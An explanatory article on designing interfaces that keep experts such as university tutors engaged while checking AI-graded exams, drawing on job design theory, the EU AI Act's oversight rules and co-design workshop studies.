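# Designing interfaces that keep experts engaged while they check AI outputs

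## Checking AI outputs as a job, and what makes a job motivating

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the assigned task of monitoring an AI system's operation or outputs and intervening when something is wrong. The overseer is often a domain expert, such as a teacher, physician or programmer, with training in the work the AI now does. Overseers see the AI's outputs and act on them through an oversight interface, which can be as simple as a spreadsheet with a column for corrections. An intervention is anything an overseer does to change an output or the system, such as correcting a result, rejecting it or asking the AI to redo it.

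Research on these interfaces has concentrated on whether overseers understand the system and can control it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) draw on organizational psychology to also consider whether the work keeps a skilled person engaged, meaning willing to give it attention and effort over time. They call what shapes this engagement work design, which is the content and organization of a person's tasks, activities, relationships and responsibilities. According to Grant, Fried and Juillerat (2012), researchers first defined job design as the opportunities and constraints built into someone's assigned tasks, and later widened it to cover how people experience and carry out their work. An oversight interface matters to job design under either definition because it largely determines which outputs an expert sees, in what order, and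 what the expert can do about them.

### From grading to checking grades

A university tutor who grades programming exams without AI reads each answer, works out what the student was attempting, compares it with the sample solution, decides on the points and perhaps writes a comment. With an AI grader, every answer already has points when the tutor opens it, and the tutor's remaining task is to find and correct the AI's misjudgments, which may be few. This still takes a grader's knowledge, because spotting a wrong mark requires some idea of the right one. But the tutor uses that knowledge less often, and seldom on a whole exam.

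Hamouche, Dettling and Wäfler (2025), in *Applying Job Design Criteria for Effective Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that designers often divide work by what the technology can do, which leaves people with "left-over" roles such as monitoring and handling exceptions. In many systems, people now only accept or reject an output. Designers then count on them to engage with whatever the AI produces, although motivation depends heavily on the work itself. But if AI takes over the routine cases, experts may have more time for the ones that need judgment.

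Organizations have people check AI outputs for practical, ethical and legal reasons. A person can take over when the system malfunctions, and can notice a discriminatory or plainly wrong output before it does harm. A person can also answer for the decision, which matters to a student who has failed, for example. Programmers review AI-written code usually mainly for practical reasons, while in grading there are also legal ones.

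The most explicit rule is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Annex III lists stand-alone high-risk uses, including some in education. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, a three-month study of tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) note that Article 14 may apply when AI grades or assesses students.

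As of December 2026, this duty does not yet apply. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July and moved the start for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. High-risk AI embedded in products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a page by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the delay covers all of sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Those sections include Article 14 and Article 26, which concerns the organizations that use the systems.

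### Approving every output and correcting a running system

People use "human in the loop" for very different arrangements. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort them by what would happen if the person did nothing. Suppose a tutor checks marks given by an AI. If no mark counts until the tutor approves it, the process can't finish without the tutor, whose role Baum and Laux compare to a gate. If the tutor can change marks until Friday, but they go out then regardless, the tutor is more like a switch, able to redirect the process but not necessary for it to run.

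Baum and Laux define a person as *in the loop* of a decision process if and only if the process cannot produce an output without that person's contribution. A person is *on the loop* if and only if the process produces an output by default, but the person can intervene to prevent, modify or override that output or to change the process itself. An older, influential scale of automation places the two arrangements at neighboring levels. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto. According to Baum and Laux, these levels differ in kind, and a scale of more and less automation hides that difference.

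Baum and Laux place human oversight in the second position. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and well placed to consciously monitor a system and intervene where necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks from AI. A tutor who clicks "approve" three hundred times without reading is in the loop but isn't overseeing anything. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and many readers take it to require a human in the decision chain. A bored person clicking an approval button could satisfy that wording. Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight to be effective, and Baum and Laux conclude that a well-organized corrective role may protect people better than a formal gate. An overseer can also be useful without changing anything. A tutor who reads a mark carefully and leaves it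 alone would have caught an error if there had been one.

The same person can hold both positions. A tutor, for instance, may have to sign off each mark and also notice when the AI grades a whole exercise too harshly. Baum and Laux see a tension here, because taking part in every decision keeps overseers engaged and familiar with the material but can reduce their critical distance. A purely corrective role requires sustained vigilance without the engagement that comes from doing the work. Much of the case for designing oversight as a job rests on this lack of engagement. When an organization moves its experts from producing to correcting, it removes one source of engagement, so the work needs another.

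Oversight can also be live or asynchronous. In live oversight, a person watches the system run and can step in at once. In asynchronous oversight, a person checks outputs or logs after the AI has acted, say once a week. Baum and Laux draw the line a little differently, at the moment an output takes effect. If a tutor reviews marks overnight before any student sees them, Baum and Laux count this as live oversight with a delay, because each mark can still change. They count review as asynchronous when it comes too late to change the decision and can only shape later ones, for example through new settings or retraining. They add an anticipatory form, in which people set limits in advance and revise them after seeing how the system behaves. In grading, one such limit could be a rule that the AI must send a tutor every exam within one point of failing.

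### Four conditions, two of which depend on motivation

Putting a prepared person in a corrective position does not make the person effective. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be the reduction of risk, and propose that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

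- *Causal power*: the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button does not count, and neither does a report that the organization ignores by default.
- *Epistemic access*: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would achieve.
- *Self-control*: the overseer can decide for any available course of action and follow through with it.
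- *Fitting intentions*: the overseer wants to reduce the risks, with due regard for the other interests at stake.

The first three together amount to moral responsibility in their sense, so they summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. All four come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. For an overseer of university admissions, the power to disregard a recommendation and report the problem can be enough, while someone beside a factory robot may need a button that stops it immediately.

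An interface can contribute directly to causal power, with a "change grade" button, and to epistemic access, with an explanation of the points. Self-control and fitting intentions, by contrast, are conditions of the person. Sterz and colleagues mention sobriety and sleep when they discuss self-control, but their most telling example is boredom. If overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so uneventful that any normal person's mind wanders, the overseer cannot stay attentive and the oversight fails. Fitting intentions can also be missing, because someone who has the right button, understands the system and is wide awake may still be unwilling to make the effort.

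Sterz and colleagues therefore list motivation as a support for both conditions, and for epistemic access too, since staying informed takes persistence. They list good job design as a support for the same three. They also describe how a reliable system can reduce motivation. When a system is nearly always right, it is rational for overseers to turn their attention elsewhere, and if nothing bad happens for a while this becomes a habit, which psychologists call learned carelessness. Overseers then accept wrong outputs, which is known as overreliance. A badly designed job can also lead people to override correct outputs in order to feel needed. These links rest on argument and on research about other kinds of work, and Sterz and colleagues say that some of the connections between particular factors and the four conditions need considerable empirical study.

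The AI Act covers the four conditions unevenly. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand the system's capacities and limits and interpret its output, which is epistemic access. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and halt the system, which takes causal power and self-control. The article also covers awareness of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for oneself. Sterz and colleagues find little in the text that corresponds to fitting intentions, because the law deals with actions rather than motives. That leaves overseers' motivation mostly to their employers and the designers of their tools. Faas and colleagues, in their study of tutors, call poor work design a failure mode of oversight in its own right.

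### Needs, job characteristics and a formula

Self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, traces motivation to three basic needs: autonomy (acting by one's own choice), competence (being effective), and relatedness (connection with other people). When work meets these needs, people are more likely to do it for its own sake. Checking an AI grader's work could frustrate all three if the interface dictates the order of exams, the AI does the skilled part, and the checker has no contact with students or colleagues. Van den Broeck and co-authors reviewed and meta-analyzed research on the three needs at work, and they end with a caution about its measures and methods.

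The theory names the needs but gives less guidance about which features of a job satisfy them. Hackman and Oldham (1976), in *Motivation through the Design of Work*, had offered an answer to that question, and tested it on 658 employees in 62 different jobs at seven organizations. They describe a job by five characteristics:

- *Skill variety*: how many different activities and skills the job involves.
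- *Task identity*: how far the worker completes a whole, identifiable piece of work, from beginning to visible outcome.
- *Task significance*: how much the job affects other people's lives or work.
- *Autonomy*: how much freedom the worker has over scheduling and procedures.
- *Feedback*: how directly and clearly the work itself shows the worker how well it is going.

The characteristics motivate people through three psychological states. Skill variety, task identity and task significance contribute to meaningfulness, the sense that the work is worth doing and makes a difference. Autonomy leads people to feel responsible for the results, and feedback gives them knowledge of those results. Hackman and Oldham reasoned that people feel good when they learn that they personally have done well at something they care about, and that this feeling makes them want to do well again. If one of the states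 is missing, the cycle stops. A tutor who takes full responsibility for fair grades but never finds out whether the corrections were right doesn't get this good feeling, and neither does one who knows the results but thinks the task is trivial. Hackman and Oldham also expected people with a strong need for personal growth to respond most to a job rich in these characteristics.

Hackman and Oldham combine the five characteristics into a single score:

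Motivating potential = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback

The model averages the first three because one can make up for another. Workers who tighten nuts on aircraft brakes use few skills, but lives depend on their work, so it can still be meaningful. Nothing in the model can make up for a lack of autonomy or feedback, so the average is multiplied by both. Each characteristic is rated from 1 to 7, so the score ranges from 1 to 343.

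The following scores for the tutor's two jobs are invented.

| Characteristic | Grading exams | Overseeing an AI grader |
|---|---|---|
| Skill variety | 5 | 2 |
| Task identity | 6 | 2 |
| Task significance | 6 | 6 |
| Autonomy | 5 | 3 |
| Feedback | 4 | 2 |
| Motivating potential | 113 | 20 |

For grading, the first three average 17/3, or about 5.7, and multiplying by 5 and by 4 gives about 113. For overseeing, they average 10/3, or about 3.3, and multiplying by 3 and by 2 gives 20.

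The scores in the second column draw on descriptions by Hamouche and colleagues of high, medium and low levels of each characteristic for work with AI, which they have yet to test in practice. In their description, task identity is low when people perform isolated actions while the AI executes most of the process. Medium autonomy includes choosing among a limited number of options the AI has generated. Low feedback is incomprehensible or late, and a tutor who corrects marks without ever hearing the outcome gets even less feedback than that. The 6 for significance may be too high. An exam grade matters as much to the student as before, but Hamouche and colleagues warn that people may see less significance in their own part once the AI has taken over the meaningful steps.

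The formula can also be used to work out which improvement would raise the score most. Raising feedback from 2 to 4, perhaps by showing the tutor which corrections held up, doubles the score for overseeing from 20 to 40. Adding two points to skill variety would raise it only to 24, and adding two to autonomy would raise it to 33. Taken at face value, these results suggest that a designer with time for one change should work on feedback. Whether that advice is sound depends on whether the characteristics really multiply.

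### The SMART model

Later researchers added more characteristics, eventually giving managers who wanted to improve a job over three dozen to consider, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Design Work to Prevent Burnout*. Parker and Knight (2024), in *The SMART model of work design*, group them under five headings: good work is stimulating, gives mastery, and is autonomous, relational and tolerable. They argue that these affect job satisfaction partly through four psychological states. Meaningfulness and fulfillment of the need for relatedness are familiar from the older theories. The other two are challenge appraisal (seeing the demands of the work as a worthwhile challenge) and activated negative affect (agitated feelings such as anxiety). Faas and colleagues, who had run design workshops with experienced graders, applied the model to oversight and matched the five headings to the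 states as follows. The grading examples in the last column are illustrations.

| Heading | Characteristics it contains | States it affects in the model | Example in checking AI grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Variety of tasks and skills, information processing, problem solving | Challenge appraisal, meaningfulness | Some answers are hard to judge |
| Mastery | Feedback from the job and from others, role clarity | Challenge appraisal, activated negative affect | Tutors know what their task is and how well they do it |
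| Autonomous | Freedom over decisions, timing and methods | Meaningfulness | Tutors choose which exams to check, and when |
| Relational | Social support, task significance, contact with beneficiaries | Meaningfulness, relatedness | Tutors can talk to each other and reach students |
| Tolerable | Low role overload, role conflict and work–home conflict | Activated negative affect | The exams to check fit into the paid hours |

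Most of Hackman and Oldham's list remains here, with some rearrangement. Task significance is now under the relational heading, alongside contact with the people who benefit from the work. Task identity is gone, although moving from grading to checking seems to reduce it more than most of the other characteristics. The largest addition is the tolerable heading, which covers two things missing from the 1976 formula: workload and role conflict, meaning incompatible expectations about one's task. A tutor who feels obliged to grade every exam personally, while the university expects them to oversee an AI that does the grading, has a role conflict that more variety or feedback will not remove.

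A designer who uses the model has to consider each of the five headings separately, because the model does not combine them into one number. The designer therefore cannot calculate that one change is worth twice another, which the older formula allowed.

### What the meta-analyses found

Later research supports the characteristics themselves. Humphrey, Nahrgang and Morgeson (2007), in *Integrating motivational, social, and contextual work design features*, pooled 259 studies with 219,625 participants. Together, 14 work characteristics explained an average of 43% of the variance (the differences between people) in 19 work attitudes and behaviors. The motivational characteristics, which include Hackman and Oldham's five, explained 34% of the variance in job satisfaction, 25% in subjective performance ratings and 24% in commitment to the organization, but only 2% in perceptions about leaving.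 Social characteristics explained a further 9% of the variance in performance ratings. This supports the separate relational heading in the SMART model and suggests that a score whose only social component is task significance is incomplete.

There is less support for multiplying the scores. Yitzhak Fried and Gerald Ferris reviewed the evidence on the job characteristics model in 1987 and found modest support for it overall. They also found that adding up the five scores predicted outcomes at least as well as the formula did. For the invented tutor, the sums are 26 for grading and 15 for overseeing, so checking is still the poorer job, but by a factor of less than two instead of nearly six. Better feedback raises the sum for overseeing from 15 to 17, the same increase as two more points of skill variety would give.

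The formula's scores also depend on how the survey scale is numbered. A scale from 1 to 7 has no true zero, so the same answers could be numbered from 0 to 6. On that scale, the two jobs score 56 and about 4.7, a ratio of twelve to one, and the same improvement in feedback triples the score for overseeing instead of doubling it. Neither job has changed, and the gap between their sums is 11 points on both scales. The formula is still a fair way to state Hackman and Oldham's idea that feedback and autonomy have no substitutes, but its scores cannot measure how much more motivating one job is than another. The 1987 result also weakens the claim that all three psychological states are strictly necessary, because if they were, one would expect the product to predict better than the sum.

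The evidence is also stronger for how people feel than for what they do. Hackman and Oldham dropped absenteeism and turnover from the model's predicted outcomes in their 1980 book *Work Redesign*, after studies had given only weak support for effects on behavior. Many of the studies behind the meta-analyses asked people about their job and their attitudes at a single point in time. Satisfied workers may well describe the same job more favorably, in which case their satisfaction explains how they rate the job, rather than the job explaining their satisfaction. Researchers have much less often changed a job and measured the effects. *Outcomes of Meaningful Work*, a later meta-analysis, notes that meaningfulness correlates so strongly with engagement, commitment and satisfaction that all four might be measures of one underlying thing. Alternatively, meaningful work might be a more direct cause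 of the other three.

Parker and Knight dealt with part of this by spacing out their measurements. After finding the five-part structure in a sample of 1,107 working people and again in one of 709, they surveyed 573 participants three times. Each of the five headings in the first survey predicted job satisfaction in the third, either directly or through the psychological states measured in the second. This supports the theory better than a single survey could, although something else could still have influenced both the headings and satisfaction. In a separate, small sample of 108 employees, scores on particular headings correlated with performance as rated by the employees' leaders rather than by the employees themselves.

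## What experts did and asked for in the co-design workshops

The surveys behind the SMART model covered jobs in general. To learn how experts experience checking an AI, Faas and colleagues ran four co-design workshops, in which the future users of a tool state their needs and build prototypes with researchers. Twelve people with grading experience took part, in groups of three. Two groups were computer science students aged 20 to 23, and two were psychology researchers aged 28 to 32, most of them doctoral students. They had almost no experience with AI support for grading. Faas and colleagues published the results in the proceedings of the 2026 conference on Intelligent User Interfaces.

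### Eighty-two answers in twenty minutes

Each group met for two sessions of two hours. In the first, participants imagined that they were tutors at a university whose rules require a person to check an AI grader's work. They received two exam exercises with 41 answers each, the points the AI had given, and a sample solution. The researchers explained that the professor had allowed only 20 minutes because the AI had already done the grading. That leaves less than 15 seconds for each of the 82 answers. Participants were supposed to try out approaches and consider how efficient and enjoyable each one would be, but they did not have to finish checking the answers.

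One of the programming questions shows what a single check involves. A small function, "bar", takes two whole numbers, x and y. If x is 5, the function returns y and stops. Otherwise it subtracts 2 from x and starts again. Students had to state for which values the function stops and for which it runs forever. If x starts at 9, it goes to 7 and then to 5, and the function stops. If x starts at 8, it goes to 6, 4, 2 and so on, and never reaches 5. The function therefore stops only if x is odd and at least 5. The grading scheme gives one point for this condition and one for stating when the function runs forever.

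According to one answer, the function stops whenever x is at least 5 and runs forever whenever x is smaller. The AI gave this 0 out of 2 points. A tutor who checks the mark has to notice that the function also runs forever for even numbers above 5, such as 8, and then decide how strict to be. The answer's condition for stopping is wrong, but its condition for running forever is only incomplete, so a strict grader would give no points and a lenient one might give one. The AI's output didn't help with this decision because Faas and colleagues had prompted the model, OpenAI's o4-mini, to return only the number of points.

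After the 20 minutes, participants wrote on sticky notes what they had tried to achieve and how they had felt, then grouped related notes into an affinity diagram. In the second session, they wrote down eight ideas in eight minutes without considering whether the ideas were feasible. Each group then chose among its ideas and had 50 minutes to build a paper mock-up of an interface.

Three of the researchers analyzed the video recordings with reflexive thematic analysis. In this method, researchers label what people say and do, group the labels into themes, and revise the themes until they are coherent. They draw on what they already know about the subject rather than trying to set it aside.

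### Regrading everything, and the alternatives

Participants in all four groups started by grading. They read an answer, decided on the points themselves and then compared their mark with the AI's. One psychologist knew that the task was to oversee the AI but graded out of habit, because the answers looked like the exams this person used to grade.

Looking back, the groups thought they could not have checked every test this way. They found the approach inefficient because it added a comparison to the full work of grading. Every group felt unsupported by the AI, and three felt they were doing extra work. Some participants were frustrated, stressed or confused. A sense of duty seems to have kept some of them checking. One of the programming groups insisted that a person must be responsible for a grade, and some participants would have been willing to finish the checking in their free time or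 on weekends.

All four groups concluded that it would be better to check only some of the tests. One way to choose them was to look for places where the AI was likely to have made mistakes, especially by giving too many points. Participants expected more mistakes in tests with zero or full points and in unusual answers. A programming tutor who concentrated on tests with full points found this efficient but unpleasant, because every correction took points away from a student and left the tutor feeling as if they had "screwed them up".

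Another tutor in the same group wanted to protect borderline students, and looked for cases where the AI had unfairly failed someone by giving too few points. This tutor thought that overly strict grading was harmful but that a few extra points were not. The tutor had a better experience than the other two members of the group. Both tutors were checking the same exam, so much of the difference may have come from whether they were looking for marks that were too high or too low. But the more satisfying approach is an incomplete check, because if every tutor corrected only the marks that were too low, all of the AI's overly generous marks would stand.

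The groups also discussed finishing the task quickly and having fun. For the programming tutors, this could mean checking the easiest tests, and one group considered picking the most enjoyable ones. Faas and colleagues count this among the approaches that participants saw more positively than regrading everything, but do not link it to a particular feeling. It might reduce the boredom and tiredness that two groups described. However, there is no reason to think that the AI makes most of its mistakes in answers that are enjoyable to read.

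Some participants also had positive feelings. One psychology group was hopeful about saving time and energy, but noted that much depended on the exercise, since the AI's marks seemed very good on one and hard to understand on the other. A member of the other psychology group felt less lonely and more secure because responsibility for the result was now shared. However, someone who feels less responsible may also check less carefully.

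### Four requirements and twelve considerations

From the discussions and mock-ups, Faas and colleagues derived four requirements for an oversight interface:

- *A clear role*: overseers want to know what their task is, what they are responsible for and what they can leave to the AI.
- *Insight into the AI*: they want to know its strengths and weaknesses and how it arrives at a result.
- *A meaningful contribution*: they want to add something of value, such as catching a correct idea that the AI missed or writing a helpful comment to a student.
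- *Exchange with peers and the AI*: they want to talk to other overseers about what they come across, and to discuss results with the AI as they would with a colleague.

The first two are connected. One psychologist thought more information about the system would have made the shift from grading to overseeing easier. Without it, a tutor can only assess the answers, as a grader does. For participants, a meaningful contribution depended partly on understanding their role, doing it well and having some control over the outcome.

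Support for the fourth requirement varied between groups. The programming groups wanted to exchange unusual answers with other tutors. Both psychology groups gave the AI a human or animal-like appearance, and one stressed that people differ in how much they want this kind of contact.

Faas and colleagues then compared the four requirements with the five headings of the SMART model and used the comparison to develop twelve considerations for designers.

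| Heading | Consideration | What designers should think about |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Skill variety | How checking can call on different skills |
| Stimulating | Meaningfulness of oversight | How overseers can contribute in a way that matters to them |
| Mastery | Understanding of the AI | Which information about its abilities and decisions helps overseers |
| Mastery | Understanding of the oversight role | How buttons and layout affect what overseers think their task is |
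| Mastery | Feedback | How to show progress and the effect of interventions |
| Autonomous | Timing autonomy | How far overseers can decide when to do what |
| Autonomous | Method autonomy | How far they can decide how to monitor and intervene |
| Relational | Relationship to peers | How overseers can connect with each other |
| Relational | Relationship to affected people | How they can see and improve their effect on others |
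| Relational | Relationship to the AI | How its appearance and manner meet social needs, and whether they impair checking |
| Tolerable | Role overload | How to keep the task manageable |
| Tolerable | Role conflicts | How to separate the overseer's responsibilities from the AI's |

Faas and colleagues present these as points to think about rather than rules, because improving one can make another worse. For instance, showing tutors how many tests they have not looked at gives them feedback, but may also overwhelm them or suggest that they should have checked everything. A closer connection to students can add to the load on tutors who already struggle to meet their responsibilities. Some needs can also be met outside the interface. A tutor who sees colleagues every day may not need a feature for contacting them.

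The considerations also differ in how much they draw on the workshops. Timing autonomy comes largely from the SMART model. Exam grading is rarely urgent, so participants already had this freedom and seldom designed anything to support it. One group valued it but gave it up to keep the overseer's role clear. The consideration about the relationship to the AI comes from the participants, because the SMART model mainly covers relationships between people. Faas and colleagues compared their list with design guidelines from Google, Apple and Microsoft and found that the guidelines already covered understanding the AI, autonomy, feedback and role overload, but largely neglected relational needs.

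### How the set-up may have shaped the answers

The most consistent observation was that experts started by regrading everything, but the wording of the task may partly explain this. The instructions first described the task as overseeing an autonomous grading system, but participants then had to imagine they were tutors whose job was to grade a test with support from an automated system. They could reasonably have concluded that the grading was still theirs to do. The observation is still useful because an employer might describe the job in the same mixed way, but it does not establish that experts would regrade everything if the instructions described only oversight.

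The participants' feelings are harder to interpret. Before they saw any answers, the researchers told them that such a task can be "very tiring, frustrating, and hard", and that people have failed to make AI systems more accurate by overseeing them. Participants then reported being tired and frustrated, and one group felt useless. These may well be honest reactions to 82 answers in 20 minutes, but every group heard the warning first, so we can't tell how much it contributed. The researchers also asked which goals would be achievable and motivating, and in the second session they asked participants for an interface that would make checking "easier and more fun". These requests probably encouraged the idea of picking enjoyable cases and some of the more playful designs.

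Faas and colleagues had o4-mini write 41 answers to each programming question. They prompted it for 21 answers worth about 100% of the points, 15 worth about 75% and 5 worth about 50%, to match the distribution of grades in the psychology exam. The same model then graded them. It may make different mistakes on its own text than on a student's, and real students may make errors that the model would not produce. If half the points are enough to pass, none of these answers was meant to fail, although one programming tutor found protecting students from failing the most satisfying goal. The psychology groups worked with answers from real exams and also began by regrading everything, so at least that observation does not depend on the artificial answers.

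Faas and colleagues do not report how many of the AI's marks were wrong or how many errors each approach uncovered. Participants' comments that an approach was efficient or inefficient were impressions. The workshops therefore offer evidence about how experts experience checking and what they want, but almost none about how well they check.

The four requirements closely match the SMART model, but this is weaker support for the model than it looks. Two of the three researchers who coded the recordings came from work and organizational psychology, and all three drew on their knowledge of the literature in the analysis. Half of the participants were experts in grading exams in the same field, so they may have known theories of job design too. People unfamiliar with these theories might have divided up their needs differently.

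The twelve participants worked in four groups of three and heard what the others in their group wanted, so their requests were not independent. A request that came up in all four groups has some weight, but one that came up in a single group may have come from one person. The psychologists and programmers differed in age and education as well as subject, and they checked different material. Any of these differences could explain why they wanted different things from the AI.

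No one built or tested the interfaces. The mock-ups show what people expected to find helpful after checking an AI's grades for 20 minutes. Faas and colleagues acknowledge this and call for longer studies and tests of individual considerations. In a later three-month study of eight tutors, they again found problems with stimulation, mastery and relatedness, but the tutors considered the work mostly tolerable. Much of the stress in the workshops may therefore have come from the 20-minute limit.

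Co-design can also run longer and take place during people's regular work. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) describes a seven-week pilot in which 21 teachers in Washington State tried an AI platform with their classes. During the two weeks devoted to grading, they reviewed the AI's feedback before returning grades to their students.

### What other experts asked for

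The request that recurs most clearly in other professions is for insight into the AI. For *Explaining It Your Way*, Weitz, Schlagowski and colleagues (2024) spent a day with five unemployment consultants in Estonia, who already used an AI tool called OTT in their daily work. OTT uses details such as education, language skills and place of residence to predict how likely a client is to find a job within 180 days. The consultants generally trusted the tool, because its predictions mostly agreed with their own judgment and because they trusted its developers. But they rarely mentioned a prediction to a client, because they couldn't have explained it. Their paper prototypes had short written explanations that opened on request, and suggestions for what the client could do next.

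Social counselors wanted similar things in *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, where Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) developed an interface for understanding and contesting the results of a welfare fraud detection system. The counselors prioritized information about the procedure and tools for exploring the system's predictions, and they wanted explanations to be brief and easy to understand.

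Both studies set out to design explanations, so it is not surprising that participants asked for them. When the Estonian consultants struggled to put their problems into words, Weitz and colleagues offered them five keywords, one of which was explainability. The graders' request for insight is better evidence that experts want explanations, because Faas and colleagues had asked them more generally about their goals, feelings and strategies. But the graders' AI gave no reasons at all, and almost anyone using it would want some.

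Experts also want to change what the AI produces, but how they want to do so depends on their role. Some of the graders left direct corrections out of their designs so that they would not slip back into grading. For *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), Google researchers interviewed ten outpatient physicians for an hour each and had them design an ideal interface for overseeing an AI that questions patients and drafts a diagnosis and treatment plan. Unlike those graders, the physicians wanted to edit the AI's notes, and they also wanted to see the full conversation with the patient. They had good reason to want to edit, because no medical advice in this system reaches a patient until a physician approves it. This requirement places the physician in the loop in Baum and Laux's sense. The consultants in Estonia, who were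 free to ignore OTT's predictions, mainly wanted to add what they knew about a client and to give the system feedback that would improve later predictions.

Experts in nearly every group expressed concern for the people affected. The graders worried about students failing unfairly. The consultants often put their clients' needs before their own convenience, and the social counselors wanted explanations to take account of how the information would affect a client emotionally. This supports the idea of a meaningful contribution, and suggests that for many experts a contribution is meaningful when it helps a particular person.

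The wish for a clear role and contact with peers is much less widespread. Weitz and colleagues report neither as a major concern. Their consultants meet six to eight clients a day and are regularly in touch with colleagues. They also treat OTT's output as a suggestion, so they have little doubt about who decides. The graders spent their time in the workshop only checking. Role confusion and loneliness may be problems mainly for people whose work is largely oversight, and less so for those who consult an AI now and then during a varied day.

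Even experts who know a tool well can find it hard to say how it should change. One consultant said they used OTT every day but never analyzed what needed improving, and another knew what the interface should show but struggled to give an example. Weitz and colleagues needed five researchers for five participants and considered that ratio necessary. The workshop also affected the consultants' attitudes. By the end of the day, one expected to use OTT more, although the tool had not changed.

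Vedadi and colleagues then built the interface their physicians had helped design and tested it in 60 simulated consultations with actors as patients. Overseeing physicians approved the AI's message to the patient, sometimes after editing it, in 93% of cases, and rated the experience as fair or better in 80%. But reviewing and editing the AI's long notes took considerable effort, and the physicians felt they had too few ways to contact the patient directly or arrange more urgent care.

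The editing also did not reliably improve the results. Independent evaluators found that the physicians' changes improved the follow-up recommendations but lowered the quality of the AI's diagnoses more often than they raised it. The physicians had no special training for the task, and they may have been editing for different purposes than the evaluators had in mind, such as billing. Still, even with the editing functions and transcript that physicians had asked for in the interviews, the work was tiring and its benefit uncertain.

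## Setting out responsibilities and leaving real choices

Overseers learn what their job is partly from the controls on the screen, so two interfaces with the same written instructions can lead them to work differently. Suppose a tutor is checking grades given by an AI. If every mark has an "accept" and a "reject" button beside it, the tutor will probably conclude that every mark needs a decision, and the only careful way to make one is to grade the answer. If there is only a "change grade" button, the marks stand unless the tutor objects, and the tutor can leave many of them unopened.

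In the co-design workshops, this uncertainty about the job led to a role conflict. Participants were supposed to oversee, but they expected themselves to make sure every mark was right, and some believed they would be held responsible for any mistake. Faas and colleagues suspect that these expectations clashed with the overseer's role. An employer can reduce such a conflict by stating who is responsible for what. Participants tried to reduce it themselves by changing the buttons.

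### Accept, correct and re-evaluate

Two of the four groups, one of programmers and one of psychologists, deliberately left out accept and reject buttons for individual tests. Their mock-ups had a single button for finishing the whole task. With this design, a tutor decides when they have checked enough instead of accepting or rejecting 82 answers one by one.

The main drawback is that, once the tutor has pressed "finish", the record does not distinguish marks the tutor read and agreed with from marks nobody opened. If a student appeals, the university cannot tell whether the tutor checked the mark. A log of opened answers would restore some of this information without requiring the tutor to make 82 decisions. The design also works only where outputs take effect by default, so that the tutor is on the loop in Baum and Laux's sense. The physicians who oversaw Google's diagnostic AI were in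 the loop, so an interface for them needs an approve button.

The same group of psychologists also separated finding errors from fixing them. Tutors first look only for marks that seem wrong, then decide how many points each flagged answer deserves. Most of the work therefore involves no grading, but tutors can't correct an obvious mistake on the spot and have to read each flagged answer twice. When they have less than 15 seconds per answer, as in the workshops, the second reading takes up significant time.

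Another idea was to let tutors ask the AI to re-evaluate a test, with further instructions if necessary. For example, the answer about the function "bar" received no points although one of its conditions was only incomplete. A tutor who thinks it deserves one point would tell the AI to give partial credit for incomplete conditions and regrade the answer, rather than enter the point directly. If the AI applies the instruction to all 41 answers, students who made the same mistake are more likely to get the same mark. But it may also change marks that were already right, which gives the tutor more to check.

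Re-evaluation also weakens the tutor's control over the result, which Sterz and colleagues call causal power, because the AI may misread the instruction or give 0 points again. A designer could make re-evaluation the normal route and keep direct correction as a last resort, so that a tutor can still enter the point after two failed requests. It is unclear whether tutors would then save direct correction for such cases or slip back into grading.

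Faas and colleagues did not compare these controls in an experiment, so the following table rests partly on reasoning about how each one works.

| Control | What a tutor may take the job to be | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject every mark | Deciding every case, and therefore grading it | Time, and probably attention toward the end |
| Change a mark, which otherwise stands | Looking for mistakes | A record of which marks someone checked |
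| Flag first, correct later | Looking for mistakes, then grading a few answers | Quick corrections and some freedom over timing |
| Ask the AI to re-evaluate | Explaining what the AI got wrong | Certainty about the resulting mark |

Participants also considered making the tutor less involved in individual answers. One suggested showing the AI's grading policy, the general rules by which it awards points, instead of the results for each test. A tutor who finds a bad rule can correct many marks at once, but will not notice when the AI misapplies a good rule to an answer.

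### Freedom given up for a clearer role

In the SMART model, freedom over timing and methods makes work more meaningful. Surprisingly, some graders designed interfaces that gave them less of this freedom. One group said they valued choosing when to do each task, but still preferred to postpone all corrections because they expected that being unable to intervene directly would remind them less of their old job as graders. Others removed the option to change a grade for the same reason. Three groups added reminders to take breaks or to finish after a certain time.

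In the exercise, participants could check the tests in any order and by any method, but they did not know which decisions were theirs or who would be accountable for the result. Faas and colleagues think this ambiguity weakened participants' sense of control. They conclude that freedom of method is not enough for meaningful work unless the overseer also knows the limits of the role. In their later study of tutors, they again list control over how and when to work as part of good oversight, along with clearly defined boundaries between the person and the AI.

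The graders' solution also differs from common design advice. According to Faas and colleagues, guidelines for human-AI interaction recommend dealing with role conflict by having the AI adapt to the user's initial behavior. In oversight, this could make things worse, because an interface that adapted to a tutor who regrades every test would make regrading easier. The graders instead wanted controls that would help them change their behavior.

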